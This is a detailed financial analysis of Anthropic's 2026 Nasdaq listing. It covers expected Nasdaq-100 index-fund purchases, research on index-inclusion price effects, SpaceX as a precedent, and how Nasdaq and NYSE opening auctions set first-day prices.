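Nasdaq will rebalance the Nasdaq-100 on Friday, December 18, and the new membership applies from Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Join Nasdaq-100 as CoreWeave’s Status Awaits Review* (2026). Funds that want to match the index exactly will buy in Friday's closing auction. Some other funds will buy earlier, and traders who expect the demand may buy before the funds do and sell to them on Friday.

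Whether 50 million to 120 million shares is a lot depends on Anthropic's daily trading volume by then. If 100 million shares trade on an ordinary day, index funds would buy the equivalent of half a day's volume to a little more than a full day's. At 25 million shares a day, they would buy two to five days' volume, most of it in one auction.

The auction can handle the money. The June auction, when FTSE Russell rebalanced its indices, was about four times the size of what JPMorgan expects from the entire December review. Finding enough Anthropic shareholders who are willing to sell is harder. JPMorgan estimates that funds and banks need about a tenth of all the shares sold in the IPO, and many of the institutions that bought those shares presumably meant to keep them.

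The lockup release, three days before the rebalancing, should make these purchases easier. Faisal valued the 303 million shares at nearly $28 billion at the late-November price, but at $121.04 they are worth about $37 billion. Employees and early investors would have to sell only about 16% of the newly freed shares to meet the $6 billion estimate of demand, or 40% to meet JPMorgan's. Some may prefer to wait, but those who want to sell a large block will have unusually predictable buyers that Friday.

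More shares will be released over the next year. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that billions remain locked up. On the same assumptions as the December estimates, the funds will have to buy between 4 and 11 more shares for every 100 that join the float. If all 303 million shares counted toward the float in March, index funds and the banks behind derivatives would need to buy about 13 million to 32million.

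This continues until the float reaches a third of the listed shares, or about 4.4 billion if 13 billion are listed. Anthropic would then count at its full listed value, nearly four times the value counted in December. If prices don't change, the total held because of the Nasdaq-100 would be between $23 billion and $49 billion. The December purchase is therefore probably about a quarter of the eventual total, and much of the rest should be bought while early investors are selling.

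### Buying that would have come anyway

Funds that follow MSCI's and FTSE Russell's indices would buy Anthropic stock whichever exchange the company had chosen. The MSCI and Russell 1000 purchases fall on earlier days than the Nasdaq-100 purchases. But funds that follow FTSE Russell's global indices will probably buy in the same closing auction as the Nasdaq-100 funds, on December 18, so counting all the Anthropic shares traded that evening would overstate the effect of the Nasdaq listing.

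Estimates for SpaceX give a rough idea of how purchases might divide among index funds. Bloomberg Intelligence, as quoted by CME Group, expects Russell 1000 and Nasdaq-100 funds together to buy 24% of SpaceX's float, and S&P 500 funds to buy 19% once the company joins that index. If Nasdaq-100 funds buy about a tenth of the float, as Nasdaq's example suggests, they will need fewer shares than Russell 1000 funds and eventually about half as many as S&P 500 funds.

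These proportions should be similar for Anthropic, because the Russell 1000 and S&P 500 weight companies by float, and funds tracking each index own about the same fraction of every member's float. Anthropic's float will be much larger by the time it can join the S&P 500, so the same fraction will amount to more shares. Most index-fund buying of Anthropic's shares would therefore probably have happened without a Nasdaq listing.

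If Anthropic had listed on the NYSE, index funds would have bought some 50 million to 120 million fewer of its shares in December, and the difference would have increased as the float grew. Those purchases are less than 1% of the company's listed shares, but they could absorb between a sixth and two fifths of all the shares released on December 15, which matters to employees and early investors hoping to sell that month.

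## Studies and cases of share prices around index entry

The more readily other investors sell, the less index funds' December purchases push up Anthropic's share price. Economists have studied such purchases since the 1980s, mostly when companies joined the S&P 500. They have found that joining an index once raised a company's share price by several percent but now barely changes it on average. Much less research covers giant new listings, and SpaceX's is the closest precedent for Anthropic's.

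### Why index-fund buying might move a price

Suppose funds must buy 5% of a company's shares by Friday because the company is joining an index. Their purchases reveal nothing about the company's prospects. In the standard theory of efficient markets, other investors see the share as one of many with similar risks and returns. If the funds' buying raises its price slightly, those investors sell to the funds and buy similar shares instead, so the price hardly changes.

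The rival theory is that investors disagree about what the share is worth, and that its current owners want more than today's price to sell. The funds have to bid the price up until enough owners sell. The rise may last, because the funds keep the shares and leave fewer for everyone else. Or it may be a temporary premium for finding sellers quickly, in which case the price falls back over the following days or weeks.

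A simple formula covers both theories:

*Price change (%) = multiplier × part of the company's shares that index funds buy (%)*

If the multiplier is close to zero, index entry has almost no effect on the share price. If it is 2, buying 5% of the shares raises the price by 10%.

### Four decades of S&P 500 studies

Two papers from 1986 found that shares of companies joining the S&P 500 rose about 3% when the addition was announced. Harris and Gurel's *Price and Volume Effects Associated with Changes in the S&P 500 List* found that nearly all of the gain disappeared within two weeks, which suggests the premium was temporary. Shleifer's *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* found that the gain lasted at least ten trading days and argued that the effect was more durable.

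Funds could not trade ahead of index changes in those years. *Buy High and Sell Low with Index Funds* (Advisor Perspectives, 2018) explains that they bought after the price had jumped and so lagged their index. S&P has announced most changes several days ahead since about 1989, but the effect grew larger at first.

Greenwood and Sammon's *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2024), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2025, gives the fullest account of what happened next. They subtracted the S&P 500's return from each company's return between the last close before the announcement and the day after entry. They also made similar calculations for other indices. The table gives the average gain over the market.

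| Period | S&P 500, all additions | S&P 500, direct additions | S&P 500, from S&P's mid-cap index | Nasdaq-100 | Russell 1000, direct additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4% | – | – | – | – |
| 1990s | 7.4% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 2000s | 5.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| 2010–2020 | 0.8% | 5.4% | −1.8% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

The 0.8% average for the last period is statistically indistinguishable from zero. S&P Dow Jones Indices found the same decline in its own study, where the median gain fell from 8.32% in 1995–1999 to −0.04% in 2011–2021, according to *S&P uncovers ‘index effect’ disappearing act*.

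The decline in the price effect is surprising because index funds now buy a much larger share of each company added. Greenwood and Sammon estimate that funds tracking the S&P 500 bought almost none of a new member's shares in the early 1990s and about 7.5% by 2020. If buying a given percentage of a company's shares had continued to move the price by the same amount, the effect would have kept growing.

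Part of the explanation is that most new members of the S&P 500 now move up from S&P's mid-cap index. Funds that follow the mid-cap index have to sell these shares just as S&P 500 funds have to buy them, so the trades roughly cancel out. This does not apply to Anthropic, which is entering its indices from outside. It is better compared with companies added directly to the S&P 500, which still gained 5.4% on average in the 2010s.

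Greenwood and Sammon attribute that high figure to Tesla, which beat the market by 53% between its announcement and its entry in 2020. But their sample has about 57 direct additions, so leaving Tesla out would lower the average only to about 4.5%. The effect has disappeared for additions as a whole, but apparently not for companies added directly, as Anthropic would be.

The other main cause is that more investors now prepare to sell to index funds. Banks have set up trading desks for index changes, and the fund manager BlackRock alone has more than 60 people working on index research. In 2020, index trackers bought 7.5% of the average new member's shares, but institutions as a group increased their ownership by only 0.65%, so other institutions must have sold nearly as much as the trackers bought. Active mutual funds were not the sellers on average, so the most likely sellers were hedge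 funds, pension funds and endowments.

Anticipation probably explains less of the decline. If traders increasingly bought ahead of the announcement, the price should rise more in the weeks before it. In the 20 trading days before the announcement, new members beat the market by 1.5% in the 1990s and by 2.4% in the 2010s, a small change. Over 100 days the increase was larger, from 9.6% to 18.7%, but that may be because S&P became more likely to pick companies whose shares had already risen.

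Some shares still jump on news that they will join an index. Voronoi's *The S&P 500 inclusion effect springboard is back in a big way* notes that Block rose 10% and Datadog 15% in July 2025 after the announcements that they would join the S&P 500, though two cases cannot overturn an average. A committee chooses the members of the S&P 500, so an announcement can surprise investors in a way that Nasdaq's published formula rarely does.

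### What the averages imply for Anthropic

Greenwood and Sammon estimate that the multiplier for S&P 500 additions, meaning the percentage rise in price for each 1% of shares bought, fell from 6.75 in the late 1990s to 0.37 in the 2010s. Nasdaq-100 funds are expected to need less than 1% of Anthropic's listed shares, which at the later multiplier would raise the price by no more than about 0.3%. But most of those shares are locked up or belong to long-term partners, and the same purchases are 4% to 11% of the shares sold in the IPO, which implies a rise of roughly 1.5% to 4%.

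The higher range seems more realistic because only shares in the float can meet the demand. It is still a rough guide, because Greenwood and Sammon found almost no relationship across individual S&P 500 additions between how much the trackers bought and how far the price rose.

The effect of a company's size is also uncertain. One estimate is that a company's shares gain an extra 18 percentage points on entry for each additional 1% of the index's total value that the company represents. But the average addition was only 0.09% of the index, so the estimate is a weak guide to very large companies and probably depends heavily on Tesla, which was more than 2%.

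The average share-price gain for companies joining the Nasdaq-100 fell from 3.9% in the 1990s to 2.0% in the 2010s, though the decline after the 2000s was not statistically significant. Greenwood and Sammon lacked announcement dates for this index, so they measured gains from ten days before entry to one day after. They also excluded any company that had listed within 100 days of joining. Anthropic will join the index 32 days after its first trade, so their sample includes no company that joined so soon after listing.

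The Russell 1000 figures suggest that predictable rules do not remove the effect. Investors can work out most additions in advance, yet direct additions gained 8.5% in the 2010s. That gain covers the period from the ranking date in May until after the change in June, which is long enough for many other things to affect a share's price.

### What index funds lose by buying new shares

Even if entry has no immediate effect on the price, an index fund can lose money by buying a share that is already too expensive. Companies have an incentive to sell stock when the price is high, and they tend to buy shares back when they think the price is low. An index fund has to match the number of shares in the index, so it buys when companies sell and sells when they buy back.

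Sammon and Shim measured the cost of index rebalancing in *Index Rebalancing and Stock Market Composition*, a January 2025 study that Alpha Architect's *Cost of Index Rebalancing* summarizes. Using US data from 1981 to 2023, they built hypothetical funds that followed the whole market and updated their holdings at intervals ranging from daily to every four years. Updating once a year instead of once a quarter would have added about 0.25 percentage points to a fund's annual return. The effect varied by decade, from a gain of 0.51 points to a loss of 0.02.

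They also built a portfolio that bought what index funds bought in these updates and bet against what they sold. It lost 4% a year on average, or 2.8% after allowing for several known patterns in share returns. The trades amounted to less than 10% of the funds' assets each year but measurably reduced the funds' overall returns. Basilico quotes an abstract, apparently from another version of the study, that gives a total cost of 0.46 to 0.69 percentage points a year.

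These figures cover all the shares that companies issue and buy back, so they do not measure the cost of fast entry. A closer measure is the part of the portfolio limited to companies entering and leaving the index. It lost 5.5% a year, but the loss was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. Funds may have done badly on newcomers because many were expensive, less profitable growth companies, which have tended to do poorly whether or not they had just joined an index. Savers lose money either way, but a longer waiting period would help them only if the newcomer's shares became cheaper in the meantime.

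Hendrix, Liu and Roberts, researchers at Dimensional, a firm that sells alternatives to conventional index funds, studied the timing of index funds' trades. According to Alpha Architect, they examined 3,488 additions to ten US indices and 2,517 deletions between 2014 and 2023, excluding companies that moved between related indices. Prices moved against the funds by more than 4% in the 20 trading days before the change, then moved back by 5.7% over the next month.

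This appears to contradict Greenwood and Sammon's near-zero average, but the Dimensional study includes many smaller companies, combines additions with deletions, and counts the days before an announcement. It also excludes companies that move between related indices, which removes the cases where one group of funds sells to another. Its results are much closer to those Greenwood and Sammon report for direct additions.

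The final auction has a smaller effect. From 2019 to 2023, additions rose by 0.09% relative to other shares in roughly the last ten seconds before the closing price was set, then lost 0.13% by the next morning. Most of the price movement against the funds comes earlier, while other traders prepare for the funds' purchases.

Sammon and Shim (2024), in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, found that over longer periods companies provide almost one share for every share index funds buy on net, probably mainly through stock pay. Greenwood and Sammon found few large share issues around the date of entry, so companies do not usually supply the shares funds need at that point. Anthropic may be an exception because its staff and early investors can sell newly released shares three days before Nasdaq-100 funds buy.

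### SpaceX's three rounds of index-fund buying

SpaceX listed at $135 a share on June 12 and peaked at $225.64 four days later. Index funds then bought its shares in three main rounds. The table uses the close before each index entry, when index funds generally buy. The November price of $139.77 comes from Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026). The other prices come from Investing.com's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* (2026) and Fund Library's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026).

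| Index joined | Close at which funds bought | Price | Change that day | Change on the next trading day | Change from purchase to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRSP | June 18 | $185.00 | −3.56% | −16.43% | −24% |
| Russell and MSCI | June 26 | $153.23 | +0.15% | +7.15% | −9% |
| Nasdaq-100 | July 6 | $160.42 | −0.98% | −6.83% | −13% |

Since 2011, the CRSP indices have admitted large IPOs after five trading days, as Morningstar (2026) explained when SpaceX joined. Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund, which holds about $2 trillion, follows one of them (Barron's, *Vanguard Funds May Get a Slice of SpaceX Before Others. Here's How*). Funds that follow these indices bought SpaceX shares just before the stock's largest one-day fall.

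That fall looks like the reversal the temporary-premium theory predicts, but SpaceX also launched its first debt offering that day, as The Star reported in *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech* (2026). The wider market fell too little to explain the drop. The S&P 500 lost 0.4% and the Nasdaq-100 0.2%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq drop as SpaceX, broader tech weakness outweighs US-Iran hopes*. The end of the CRSP purchases and the bond sale may both have contributed, but the price record is not enough to separate their effects.

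The next round of index entries was the best example of other investors meeting the demand. Investors had known since about the first day of trading that SpaceX would join the Russell and MSCI indices at the end of June, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX closes up 19%, secures MSCI, FTSE fast-track index inclusion* (2026). Randewich's *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next*, for Reuters, reported that they traded about $19 billion of its shares on June 26, almost half of it in the final minutes. The number of shares traded was twice the previous day's.

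Melissa Roberts of the investment bank Stephens had estimated that Russell funds needed to buy more than $4 billion of SpaceX shares. About twice that amount traded in those last minutes, which is plausible because MSCI funds were buying at the same close. Yet SpaceX ended the day up only 0.15%. The S&P 500 fell 0.44% and the Nasdaq-100 fell 1.56%, judging by the index figures shown with Duprey (2026), *SpaceX Joins Nasdaq-100 on July 7*. Even relative to the Nasdaq-100, SpaceX gained less than 2 percentage points.

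SpaceX shares then rose 7.15% on Monday, when a temporary premium would have been disappearing. Some buyers may have been responding to Nasdaq's confirmation, after Friday's close, that SpaceX would join the Nasdaq-100 on July 7. But the rules had already made its entry very likely, and the shares lost most of their early-week gain on Wednesday, July 1.

### The Nasdaq-100 entry in July

JPMorgan estimated that passive funds would buy $4.3 billion of SpaceX shares when it joined the Nasdaq-100. At the July 6 closing price, that was about 27 million shares, or a third of an average day's trading in the preceding week. The estimate may have been low. SpaceX entered with a weight of 1.34%, according to LSEG figures in Al Jazeera's *SpaceX shares slide as it joins the tech-heavy Nasdaq-100* (2026). If funds tracking the index held $800 billion, they needed about $10.7 billion of shares, which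 was still less than an average day's trading.

SpaceX rose 4.7% from the June 26 close, just before Nasdaq's confirmation, to July 6, while the S&P 500 gained about 2.4%. The difference is within the range suggested by research on index additions, but it had vanished by the end of the next day. Measured to the July 7 close, which is roughly how Greenwood and Sammon measure the effect, SpaceX lost 2.5% while the S&P 500 gained about 2%, a loss of more than 4 percentage points relative to the market.

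Technology shares were weak on July 7, but that explains only part of SpaceX's 6.83% drop. The S&P 500 fell 0.45% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.16%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower on AI trade rotation, rising oil prices* (2026). Among other space companies, Rocket Lab lost 10%, and Intuitive Machines and AST SpaceMobile each lost more than 6%, according to TIKR's *SpaceX Stock Slides During Historic Nasdaq Debut*. None of them had just joined the Nasdaq-100, so investors turning against the space sector probably caused most of SpaceX's drop.

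More than a dozen brokerages, including several of SpaceX's IPO underwriters, also began covering the company that day with top ratings, Al Jazeera reported. Their reports could have lifted the price, offsetting some of the fall that followed the funds' purchases.

SpaceX's case shows that a giant company's shares can fall when it enters the Nasdaq-100, even with billions of dollars of expected buying, but it cannot show what the price would have been without that buying. The shares moved by more than 4% on eight of the fifteen trading days after their debut, so a typical entry effect of 2% or 3% would be impossible to pick out. Traders also knew the approximate entry dates, so any rise due to the purchases could have come well before the purchases were made. Rimes' *SpaceX lists on Nasdaq* (2026), a guide from an index-data company, set out the expected sequence of index entries, including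 one into the Nasdaq-100 around July 1.

### Anthropic's 8% rise on December 3

Anthropic's shares rose 8% on December 3 and closed at $121.04, before Nasdaq announced that evening that the company would join the Nasdaq-100. MarketWatch reported that the announcement came late on Thursday, and at 8:19 p.m. in New York, EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Schedules Dec. 11 Announcement for Nasdaq-100 Changes* (2026) still described the entry as unconfirmed.

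Index entry is a poor explanation for the shares' 8% rise on December 3, because nothing about it appears to have changed during trading that day. Bloomberg had worked out the December 21 date more than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had passed the ranking date on November 30, and JPMorgan had published its estimate of the buying on December 1. Some investors may still have bought on December 3 because they expected the announcement.

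The shares gained about another 2% after the close, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). This gain is more likely to be a response to the announcement, but after-hours trading is usually thin, and 2% is small for a share that had just gained 8% in a day.

### Who gains and who pays

If the December purchases temporarily raise Anthropic's share price, index-fund savers will overpay whoever sells to the funds. For example, if the funds spend $6 billion at a price 3% higher than it would otherwise have been, they overpay by about $175 million. That is roughly $2 for every $10,000 of the $800 billion invested in line with the index.

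Employees and early investors who sell newly released shares that week would receive some of the $175 million. A 3% difference matters more to them because they may be selling a large part of their wealth at once. A higher share price would also let Anthropic pay its staff with fewer shares.

Traders who bought ahead of the funds would receive the rest if they timed their purchases well. A trader who bought SpaceX at the June 26 close and sold to Nasdaq-100 funds on July 6 made 4.7%, but one who waited two more trading days to buy lost 6.1%. These traders also provide a service by having shares available when the funds need them. Greenwood and Sammon's results suggest that competition among such sellers has reduced what funds pay for this service.

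The larger risk for savers is that a newly added stock is overpriced for reasons unrelated to the index. A saver with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund on July 6 acquired about $134 of SpaceX. That holding was worth about $91 by the end of July and about $117 in November. The $17 loss as of November is 0.17% of the saver's investment, but the same percentage of $800 billion is around $1.4 billion. Broader funds had less exposure. Vanguard expected SpaceX to make up 1% or less of its affected exchange-traded funds, according to the Miami Herald.

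Unlike a temporary premium, this cost can turn into a gain. If Anthropic's shares keep rising after December 18, the same savers will have gained from early entry.

### Whether a longer wait would protect savers

Individual investors who objected to Fast Entry pointed out that a shorter wait gives the market less time to settle on a price. CME Group warned before SpaceX's listing that index funds could pay "elevated valuations". Michael Field, a strategist at Morningstar, told Reuters that some fund managers were unhappy with SpaceX's fast entry and that Morningstar thought the stock was overvalued.

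Research on delay gives the critics some support. According to Alpha Architect, Arnott, Brightman, Kalesnik and Wu found in *The Avoidable Costs of Index Rebalancing* (2023) that simple changes, such as trading before other index funds or waiting 3 to 12 months after an index change, could raise a fund's return by up to 0.23 percentage points a year. That is close to Sammon and Shim's estimate for annual updating. But both results concern index changes in general, and a rule that helps on average may hurt with the largest companies, which affect a fund's return the most.

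S&P announced Tesla's index entry 32 days ahead, much longer than usual. Funds that waited for the official date paid a price that had risen 53% more than the market. Greenwood and Sammon note that other good news about the company may have caused part of the rise, but the funds paid the higher price whatever the cause. These funds had also missed Tesla's gains over the ten years since its IPO.

Anthropic may turn out to be another example. Because of FTSE Russell's lock-down, Russell 1000 funds will buy on December 11 instead of November 25, which was around the start of the nearly 50% rise that took the shares to $121.04. Unless the price falls sharply before they buy, the delay will cost them far more than the typical effect of index entry.

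With SpaceX, however, funds that waited longer mostly paid less. CRSP funds paid $185 a share after five trading days. Nasdaq-100 funds paid 13% less after fifteen days, although Russell and MSCI funds had paid even less after ten. Under Nasdaq's old waiting period, SpaceX could not have joined the index before the end of September, when its shares cost $150.86, 6% less than Nasdaq-100 funds had paid in July.

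Funds that follow the S&P 500 cannot buy SpaceX before June 2027 or Anthropic before November 2027. The prices they pay will allow a direct comparison between a wait of 15 trading days and one of at least a year, but only for two companies.

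## How the first trade is set and how Anthropic's shares traded

Anthropic's choice of Nasdaq also determined how its shares got their first market price. Both exchanges open a newly listed share with an auction. On Nasdaq, a computer calculates the price and an underwriter decides when the auction takes place, while on the NYSE a trader at a specialist firm sets the price. According to 凤凰网, Business Insider reported in September that the choice of exchange does not usually determine how a share performs.

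### How Nasdaq opens a new share

A newly listed share cannot trade on any exchange until its listing exchange has opened trading in it. On the morning of the first day, brokers send their customers' orders to Nasdaq, which holds them for the opening auction. Customers can change or cancel their orders while Nasdaq holds them. A *limit order* gives the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest price a seller will accept. A *market order* gives no price and trades at whatever price the auction produces.

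Nasdaq then starts to publish an *indicative price*, the price at which the shares would open if the auction took place at that moment. It also publishes the number of shares that would trade and the surplus of buy or sell orders. Nasdaq updates these figures every few seconds or faster, so investors can enter sell orders if they think the price is too high, or buy orders if they think it is too low. For an IPO, this stage lasts at least about ten minutes and has no fixed end.

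The lead underwriter decides when the share is ready to trade. Its bankers know which institutions received shares in the IPO and can call them to ask whether they would sell at the indicative price. When the bank is satisfied, it tells Nasdaq, looks at the expected price once more and approves it. Nasdaq's system then calculates the final price and checks it against limits the bank has chosen. If the price has moved too far, the wait continues. Otherwise, all matching orders trade at once at a single price, and ordinary trading begins.

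Nasdaq's formula selects the price at which the most shares would change hands. If two prices tie, it selects the one that leaves the smaller surplus. Further tie-breaking rules follow, the last of which selects the price closest to the IPO price.

### A small example

Suppose a company has sold shares in its IPO at $20. One investor enters a market order to buy 300 shares, and others enter the limit orders in the second and third columns.

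| Price | Limit orders to buy | Limit orders to sell | Total that buyers want at this price | Total that sellers offer at this price | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | 200 | 600 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| $25 | 300 | 500 | 800 | 1,400 | 800 |
| $24 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 900 | 900 |
| $23 | 500 | 300 | 1,700 | 500 | 500 |
| $22 | 0 | 200 | 1,700 | 200 | 200 |

At $24, buyers want 1,200 shares: the 300 in the market order, plus 200, 300 and 400 from investors with limits of $26, $25 and $24. Sellers with limits of $24 or less offer 900. No other price would let as many shares trade, so the stock opens at $24, which is 20% above the IPO price. Everyone pays or receives $24, including the buyer who would have paid $26. Buyers want 300 more shares than sellers offer, so some of the orders with a $24 limit go unfilled.

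Suppose a second market order, to buy 400 shares, arrives just before the opening. At $24, still only 900 shares can trade, but at $25 buyers now want 1,200 and sellers offer 1,400, so the opening price rises to $25. This is why an indicative price can move a long way in the hours before a large IPO opens, even if nobody has learned anything new about the company.

### How the NYSE opens a new share

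Each stock listed on the NYSE has one *designated market maker*, a trading firm responsible for keeping trading in that stock fair and orderly. The company chooses this firm before it lists. On the day of the IPO, one of the firm's traders stands on the trading floor, watches the electronic orders on a screen and talks to the brokers gathered around. A representative of the underwriters usually stands nearby.

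The trader announces a price range in which the share is likely to open, waits for new orders and narrows the range as they come in. After consulting the underwriters, the trader sets a price and opens the share. The market maker can also trade with its own money. In the example, it could sell the missing 300 shares at $24, so that every buyer with a limit of $24 or more gets the full order. It would have to buy those shares back later, at a loss if the price had risen. On Nasdaq, no firm has a duty to do this, although any trader who sees the surplus of buy orders can send a sell order.

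A person can notice that a large seller is holding back, or that an order looks like a typing mistake, and wait. But a designated market maker has its own money at stake and may misjudge the price, while Nasdaq's formula is public and treats every order alike. The two auctions also differ less than the exchanges' marketing suggests, because bankers decide when a Nasdaq auction happens and computers handle most of the orders in an NYSE auction.

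### Facebook's opening in 2012

The main argument against Nasdaq's system is what happened on May 18, 2012, when Facebook's shares began trading. Facebook had sold them at $38, and Nasdaq planned to open trading at about 11 a.m. Its software calculated an opening price, then checked whether anyone had cancelled an order during the calculation. If someone had, it started again. So many investors had placed orders that new cancellations kept arriving before the software could finish. Nasdaq's managers eventually had a backup system skip the check, and the shares opened at about 11:30.

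The bypass created a worse problem because the auction left out orders and cancellations from roughly the previous 20 minutes. The SEC found in its 2013 case against Nasdaq that more than 30,000 orders then sat in the system for over two hours. Many brokers did not learn until about 1:50 p.m. which of their trades had gone through. The Swiss bank UBS, whose systems had kept resending orders when no confirmation arrived, put its loss at more than $350 million.

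By some estimates, trading firms lost about $500 million. Nasdaq offered up to $62 million in compensation and paid about $42 million. It also paid a $10 million penalty to settle the SEC's case, then the largest the SEC had imposed on an exchange.

Nasdaq has fixed the flaw and given the lead underwriter control over the moment of opening. An SEC rule now requires exchanges to test the systems that open IPOs, maintain backups and report failures. We can therefore infer little from the 2012 breakdown about the chance of a failure in 2026. It is better evidence of how expensive a failure can be. The breakdown also gave companies a reason to avoid Nasdaq for some years. Twitter listed on the NYSE in 2013 and Alibaba in 2014, although both may have had other reasons.

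The NYSE has had opening failures too. On January 24, 2023, an employee's mistake with a backup system stopped the opening auctions in many NYSE-listed shares, and traders on the floor did not prevent it. Some prices swung wildly in the first minutes, and the NYSE cancelled trades in more than 250 securities.

### Research on the NYSE's floor

The best study of whether the floor improves trading is *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (2025), by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch. The NYSE closed its floor on March 23, 2020 because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. Markets were in a panic that month and trading conditions were getting worse everywhere, so the three economists compared the change in trading for shares that had relied on the floor with the change for shares that had not.

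They found that the closure raised trading costs, made prices more volatile and increased pricing errors (brief departures from the price that later trading settles on). The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions. This suggests that people on the floor improve ordinary auctions at the NYSE.

The result is harder to apply to an IPO on Nasdaq. The shares in the study already had a price from the day before, whereas shares in an IPO have none. Designated market makers also kept working remotely during the closure, so the study mostly measures the loss of floor brokers and face-to-face contact. The electronic trading in the study was the NYSE's emergency arrangement. Nasdaq designed its auctions to run without a floor, so they may not have the same weaknesses.

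Human judgment could be more valuable in an IPO, because there is no earlier price to go by. But it does not guarantee an opening price near the day's closing price. Two of the NYSE's best-known technology IPOs of 2025 moved a long way between the open and close of their first day. Figma rose 36%, from $85 to $115.50, and Klarna fell 12%, from $52 to $45.82.

### Anthropic's first day

At 9:50 a.m. in New York on November 19, the indicative price for Anthropic was $99.60, 20% above the IPO price of $83. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic opens 20% above its $83 IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) took the figure from a post on X, and its headline wrongly gave that as the opening price. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price.

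The first trade probably came shortly before noon. *Anthropic shares jump 34% in Nasdaq debut after record IPO* (Harmantas, 2026) reported the opening price at 12:07 p.m., and *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Euronews, 2026) followed a minute later. Very large IPOs often start trading two hours or more after the market opens at 9:30, so the wait does not suggest a technical problem.

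During that wait, the indicative price rose by about 12%. The final price was above the roughly $105 implied by informal "grey markets", where people had bet on Anthropic's shares before they listed. Those markets had implied a 27% gain (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

The shares fell from their opening price to near $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported. The closing price was 13% below the opening price but still 17% above the IPO price. The shares fell further after hours, to $92.60.

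Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares that day, according to MarketWatch. That is about three quarters of the number sold in the IPO, though some shares must have changed hands several times. Investors traded about $15 billion in the first minute, roughly twice as much as when SpaceX opened. At the opening price, that is about 135 million shares, and much of it was presumably the opening auction. The first-minute total was more than four times the value of Facebook's opening auction, and Nasdaq's system evidently handled it.

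| Date | Price | Amount | Compared with the IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18 | IPO price | $83.00 | – |
| November 19 | First trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19 | Close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20 | Close | $88.30 | +6% |
| November 24 | Lowest trade | $75.61 | −9% |
| November 24 | Close | $81.91 | −1% |
| December 3 | Close | $121.04 | +46% |

### SpaceX's first day

SpaceX opened on Nasdaq in June under the same procedure, but people who bought at the opening gained about 7% by the end of the day. SpaceX had sold its shares at $135. They opened at about $150, 11% above that price, and closed at about $161, 19% above it.

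SpaceX closed its first day up 19% and Anthropic closed up 17%, but they differed in how much of that gain had already happened when trading began. Both shares went through the same auction, so Nasdaq's procedure alone cannot explain why one opening price proved too low and the other too high.

The wider market's fall accounts for some of the drop in Anthropic's share price. The Nasdaq Composite was up more than 1% after Anthropic opened, according to Constantin, but finished the day down 2.3%. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main US indices ended at seven-month lows because investors were worried about the outlook for AI. Buyers willing to pay $111.50 at midday may not have been willing to by mid-afternoon.

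### What Nasdaq could influence

Nasdaq was responsible for running an orderly auction, and it appears to have done so. The first-day accounts by EconoTimes, Stan and Constantin do not mention a trading halt, stuck orders or a brokerage outage. All three are short, so they could have left out a minor problem, but a breakdown like Facebook's would have been the main story.

The fall after the opening does not show that the auction went wrong. An auction can only include the orders that investors send to it, so no formula could have allowed for any holders who waited to see the opening price before deciding to sell. Trading pauses could not have done much either. US exchanges, including the NYSE, pause a newly listed share for five minutes if its price stays about 10% away from its recent average, but a 13% fall spread over half an hour might not trigger a pause.

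A designated market maker might have opened Anthropic at a lower price by waiting longer for sellers to appear or by selling shares from its own account. But with $15 billion of shares trading in a minute, the firm would have had to risk a very large sum to change the price much. Klarna's first day on the NYSE is also a reason to doubt that a human trader would have done better, because its shares fell almost as far from their opening price as Anthropic's did.

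Buyers at the opening price of $111.50 paid $15 billion for shares that were worth about $1.9 billion less at the close. The sellers gained by that amount. Anthropic received $83 for each share it sold, regardless of the auction price.

Nasdaq's closing auction in Anthropic's shares uses much the same method as the opening one. Its largest test so far will come on December 18, when index funds are due to buy. The research on the NYSE's floor is more relevant to this auction than to the IPO opening, because Anthropic's shares will have traded for a month by then. But that research does not directly compare the two exchanges, so it does not show whether index funds would pay less at an NYSE close.

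### The fall below the IPO price

Anthropic and its underwriters negotiated the $83 IPO price the night before trading began, without Nasdaq's involvement. They sold the 1.127 billion shares for about $16 billion less than the shares were worth at the first day's close. But by the following Tuesday, $83 looked slightly too high.

On November 20, the second trading day, the shares closed at $88.30. They fell below the $83 IPO price before the market opened on November 24 (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). The lowest trade that day was at $75.61. The shares then recovered to close at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). That was the lowest close, though some later accounts, including Parekh's, give it as the lowest price.

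At their lowest, the shares were 34% below their peak of $115. Nobody offered a clear cause at the time, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). The technology analyst Dan Ives said Anthropic "remains bumpy as investors add risk to other names", while Parekh blamed a wider retreat from AI shares. Options traders had traded almost 500,000 contracts by noon, some betting on further losses and others on a rebound.

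The underwriters' choices may have made the fall steeper. Underwriters buy back shares in many IPOs when the price falls, but these had used their whole over-allotment option by November 20, when the price was still above $83, so they probably had little left to buy back four days later. Listing on the NYSE would not have changed this.

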